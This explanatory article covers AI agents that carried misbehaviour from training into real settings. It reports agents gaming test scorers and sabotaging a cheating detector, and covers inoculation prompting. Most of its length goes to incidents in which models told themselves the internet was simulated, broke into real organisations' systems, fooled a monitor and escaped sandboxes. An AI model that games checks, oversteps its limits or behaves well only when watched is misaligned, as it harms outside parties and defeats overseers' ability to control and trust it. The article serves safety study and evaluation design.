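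The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without completing the tasks, but they held back because they thought the scorer would check how they had got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI did not check this, so much of the attack was an attempt to get around a check that didn't exist.

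Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help others. This is hard to explain as each agent repeating a tactic that had earned it a reward. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which agents worked together with an approved tool. If so, the agents carried over a general habit of cooperating, which is useful in most settings.

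The incident is good evidence that behaviour from training can reappear elsewhere, but it can't show how much of that behaviour came from training. METR's investigation did not cover that question, and OpenAI did not train a second copy of the model without the faulty tasks.

OpenAI tested how much the setting matters by measuring how often a model would compromise systems outside its task, first with the brief instructions OpenAI uses for research and then with the instructions and surrounding software of its released products. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. The model was the same, so the habit depends at least partly on the setting. But the tendency was still there, and even the lower rate can be too high. If the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, for example, 10,000 difficult tasks would still produce about 50 break-ins.

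### Experiments on learning to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) deliberately induced cheating in a language model to find out whether rewarding it causes wider misbehaviour. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks. One trick was to end a program early in a way that made every test appear to pass.

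The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its results on all their misalignment tests got sharply worse, though nobody had trained it on anything in those tests. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. The detectors it produced were only 65% as effective as those from a model without this training. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning showed an intention to deceive them in half of its responses.

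Three remedies worked:

- The researchers could stop the model from cheating in the first place.
- They could make its safety training more varied. Safety training that used only ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent.
- They could tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model cheated in over 99% of cases.

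The last remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to give the model instructions that allow cheating during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model normally associates cheating with other bad behaviour, so learning to cheat makes it behave worse in general, but that a model told it may cheat can learn to do so without learning to disregard what people want. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in four experiments in which models learned from examples of bad behaviour. Explicitly asking for the behaviour during training reduced how much of it the models learned, with little loss of useful skills.

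MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model how to cheat and chose tasks where it could, so their figures don't show how often this happens in normal training. Anthropic later trained a large model on a more realistic mixture of 80 environments. In each, either a model had cheated during a real training run or a review had found that one could. The resulting model sometimes attacked other organisations' simulated systems to complete a task. In Anthropic's simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, it attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's released models never did.

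These experiments are the best evidence that agents carry habits from low-stakes settings into more serious ones. They compare models with and without the faulty training, which was not possible in the Hugging Face incident. Their weakness is that most of the serious settings were also simulated.

### "This is only a simulation"

Inoculation prompting separates a context where cheating is allowed from others where it isn't, which helps only if the agent can tell them apart. In 2026, several agents either couldn't tell such contexts apart or acted as if they couldn't.

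In July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, its first account of the hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic accepted that the models had mostly believed their instructions, which said the tests were simulated, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

In September, Anthropic revised that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

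In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and fifteen real systems installed it. Early on, the model had reasoned that if the internet was real, this would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026.

To test this belief, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said 88% of the time that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was live stopped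 it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

At one point the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers interrupted to ask why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

Training in simulators could produce this kind of error even without rewarding it. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 environments an agent has encountered were simulated, and it then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds are still 999 to 100 in favour of a simulation, so the chance that the internet is real is about 9%. That estimate is correct, but the agent would be wrong to treat 9% as zero. If completing the task earns 1 point and attacking a real company loses 100, the attack loses about 8 points on average.

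Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations. It also looked for cases in training where Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the setting was simulated. In one, the model bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Such cases made up about 0.025% of training attempts and were concentrated in a group of tasks that involved using websites or programs on a screen. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The excuses became less common during training, which counts against the simplest version of the worry, that reward steadily strengthens the excuse. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

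A mistaken belief in a simulation doesn't explain every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with a notice on the company's system forbidding access, the share of replays with activity against the company fell from about 69% to 23%. An explicit instruction from the person in charge stopped the activity completely.

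OpenAI (2026) reported both kinds of failure in August. In a test by Irregular, a security company, the instructions said there was no internet access, but an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its test, so they had no similar reason to think they were offline. GPT-5.6 Sol still used outside accounts and services in ways the institute had not approved, though the instructions hadn't explained how the agents could use the internet.

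A model's mistaken belief can also mislead the programs that monitor it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### Correcting an agent while it is cheap to do so

The same facts support a more hopeful argument. If an agent breaks a rule in a sandbox, its trainer has a chance to change its behaviour before anyone gets hurt. A grader told that the task was impossible could give the highest reward to the seven honest reports in the example above.

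Anthropic has built training environments on this principle. It takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the agent only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. To measure the effect, it took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued the training with a wider range of such environments and others that teach appropriate limits. It then scored biased reasoning in simulated tests from 1 to 10, where 1 is best:

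| | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Partly trained model | 5.2 | 6 |
| Finished Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Continued with more of these environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The remaining training reduced biased reasoning on its own, but the extra environments more than doubled the improvement. A language model scored the tests, which were all simulated, so the result doesn't show how often failures would occur in real use.

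Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with an early set of these environments and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them, but it now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake.

The concern about laziness was reasonable, because an agent often can't tell an impossible task from a hard one. Suppose an agent scores 1 point for solving a task or for stopping when the task is impossible, and nothing otherwise. If it would solve 30% of possible tasks by carrying on, stopping has the higher expected score whenever it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is above 23%. It will therefore abandon many tasks that it could have solved.

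If stopping earns only 0.2 points, the agent should carry on until that chance reaches 60%. But cheating becomes more tempting on a task the agent knows to be impossible. A trick that earns 1 point if it goes unnoticed, and has a 25% chance of doing so, is now worth 0.25 points on average, which is more than stopping earns, unless the grader also penalises the attempts it catches. A trainer therefore needs both a reward for giving up and graders that detect cheating reliably.

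Asking for help raises a similar conflict. The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released had also been penalised in training for asking unnecessary questions. Someone who uses an agent all day will want fewer interruptions, but asking whether a website is part of the task takes a few seconds and might prevent a break-in.

An agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software kept the task running. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts it kept exploring, and it eventually broke into another organisation's system.

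Instructions can lose their effect during long tasks. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction also came partly from instructions, so it may not last through a task that takes days, though the two experiments used different models.

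OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an attempt to correct this. The company gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model kept looking for ways around its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer, which helped it follow them. The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. In the first few weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

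OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents and did not cover most research evaluations, so a correction in one setting left another exposed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of evaluations would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

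### Forecasting behaviour before release

A trainer would prefer to find such failures before anyone uses the agent. *Deployment simulation* estimates how an agent will behave after release by running it in realistic copies of the situations it will face.

OpenAI recreated, on a small scale, some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI also found that better results on tests built from real failures led to safer behaviour in actual use, which suggests that such tests have some predictive value. It gives no figures for either finding. An agent may behave better in a recreated situation by chance, or because the copy is imperfect.

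Anthropic built simulations after its own incidents. In one, the model had to find hidden information, but the only solution lay outside the systems it was allowed to attack. In another, it had ordinary programming and data tasks that it could complete only by going outside its sandbox.

| | Severely harmful act in the hacking test | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
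| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking test correctly picks out Mythos 5, which had caused the most worrying incident. But Anthropic designed the test with that incident in mind, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, yet it did no worse in the simulation than models with no such record. The two tests also rank the models differently. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

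Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict any of this. None combined a hacking task that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. Developers can use a simulation to predict an agent's behavior only in the situations they think to include.

Even a well-designed simulation would miss rare failures. If an agent completes 150 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails in less than about 2% of runs. To rule out a failure rate of one in 47,000 with the same confidence, like that of the first three incidents Anthropic found, the tester would need about 140,000 runs without a failure.

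### Agents that can tell practice from the real thing

These forecasts assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it knows it is in a test. In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking test where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it reasoned that the situation was at least partly fake. In 76% of these runs it thought everything was simulated, and in the rest it thought the computers were real but the people were not. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only when they said that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so the results are hard to interpret. The models might have behaved well on the real internet, or they might have found a reason to call that a simulation too.

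The opposite error, in which tests understate how often an agent breaks rules, is more dangerous. Suppose an agent breaks rules 20% of the time in real use but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate is 2%, a tenth of the true one. If the tests are made more realistic and it recognises only half of them, the measured rate rises to 10%, even though the agent is no worse than before.

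*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin as an example of correct behaviour for the wrong reason. An agent that has learned to behave well only when a grader may be watching would look just as good in training as one that has learned to respect limits, and more training on the same tests could make the difference harder to detect. There are small signs that Mythos 5 responds to who is watching. When Anthropic asked whether its actions might be doing real harm, it admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that nobody would read the answer.

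Trainers can make an agent's behaviour depend less on its guess about whether it is in a simulation. If graders penalise reckless acts in simulations as they would elsewhere, recognising a simulation no longer gives the agent a reason to be reckless. Trainers can't do this for every task, since an agent learning to test security has to attack something. But they can teach it to check whether it has permission to touch a system, rather than whether the system is real. Opus 4.7's response to the notice forbidding access suggests that this can work, at least for an agent that is mistaken about its limits. It would not help with an agent that respects its limits only when observed.

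A limited release to real users gives evidence that no simulation can, but failures at that stage have real consequences. During OpenAI's internal trial, its long-running model was supposed to post some results only to a company chat channel. After an hour of trying, it found a gap in its sandbox and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.
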